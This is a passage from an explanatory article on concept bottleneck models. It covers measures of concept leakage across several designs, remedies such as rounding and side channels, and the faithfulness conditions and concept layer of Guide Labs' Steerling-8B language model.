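A more sensitive test uses concepts that should be useless for predicting the class. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, weakest first. It trains one linear classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the predicted values, then compares their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. If the classifier trained on predicted values scores much higher, those values are leaking information. In the paper's illustration,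 a network that has to recognise men encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied two measures based on information theory to four designs. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept has about the class, compared with the true concept. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts have about each other. In the example of the striped animals, the true value tells nothing about colour and the predicted value reveals it completely. The results, from one training run per design, were:

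| Design | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers, which gives them more room for other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) criticises them for this, and the figures support the criticism, although a single run can't show how much they would vary. The energy-based design has a leakage score near zero because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts, so nothing needs to leak through them. A low score is therefore encouraging only if the model's predictions depend on its concepts.

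Rounding the predicted concept values is the simplest remedy for leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested it on artificial data in which the concepts revealed nothing about the class. Accuracy was high with unrounded values but fell to about 50% with rounded ones, as it should. The paper also tried averaging several predictions for each concept, which produces fractions again. Accuracy rose, which suggested that leakage had returned.

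Rounding lowers accuracy when the named concepts don't determine the class. Engineers can add a side channel, a direct route from the input to the class for whatever the concepts miss. But Koh and colleagues point out that the side channel may also use the concept someone is trying to correct. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead restricts which concepts may influence which others and which classes, and reports that this reduces leakage.

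### Agreement and validity in a language model

In August 2026, the developer Guide Labs described an attempt to build concepts into a large language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* calls an explanation faithful, relative to a chosen set of interventions, if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, is that the explanation's scores predict the effects of those interventions to within a stated tolerance. The second, validity, is that training prepared the model for the altered states the interventions create.

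The paper applies these conditions to other methods. A classifier that reads a concept from a hidden layer fails the agreement condition, because the network may not use the concept. A deletion test that fills gaps with arbitrary values fails the validity condition. By the same standard, TCAV predicts only the direction of a very small change, and ordinary training does not prepare a network for a large move along v.

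Leakage can satisfy both conditions. In the example of the striped animals, raising the value from 0.7 to 1 should raise the score by 10 × 0.3 = 3, and it does, but the concept's name leaves out some of what the value encodes. The paper calls this a failure of semantic faithfulness and gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender. It therefore adds three conditions: the explained values must be part of the computation, their names must describe them accurately, and together they must account for a minimum share of the prediction, with the remainder reported.

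Guide Labs built Steerling-8B to meet all five. Just before the output, the model splits its hidden representation into concepts and a remainder, so the score of each possible word is a sum:

score of a word = sum of the concepts' contributions + remainder

For example, if "medicine" contributes 2.1, "formal tone" 0.4 and the remainder 0.9, the score is their sum, 3.4. Removing "medicine" must therefore lower the score by exactly its stated contribution, to 1.3. Training replaces random words with a mask symbol and teaches the model to restore them, so the model has already seen inputs with missing words. This makes it valid to measure a word's importance by masking it and recording the change in the score.

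The concepts needed more labels than people could supply. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and further steps merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. Guide Labs then trained an annotator that labelled about 1.5 trillion tokens of text. Another language model rated the annotations from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more, meaning that the concept was at least minimally present, counted as a success. People rated a smaller sample about 0.4 points higher than the model did.

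To measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, the researchers trained models with and without it, using amounts of computation that varied about a thousandfold. They report that the reduction stayed fixed as the models grew. Larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and passed more of each prediction through the concepts instead of the remainder. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. These are the developer's own measurements.

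The paper states that its guarantees cover specified questions and not the whole model, which is narrower than "interpretable" suggests. Knowing that "medicine" raised a word's score doesn't explain why the layers below activated "medicine". Masking one word at a time can miss causes that can substitute for each other, as deleting one feature at a time can. Training the model to restore hidden words makes this more likely, because the model can often guess the missing word from its neighbours.

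The improvement with size is also weak evidence against leakage. Accurate concept predictions can still contain extra information, as the bottleneck experiments showed, and the sum is exact regardless of what each value encodes. A direct check on the paper's example would test whether, among texts that are equally about sports, the value for "sports" still predicts the gender of the people mentioned.
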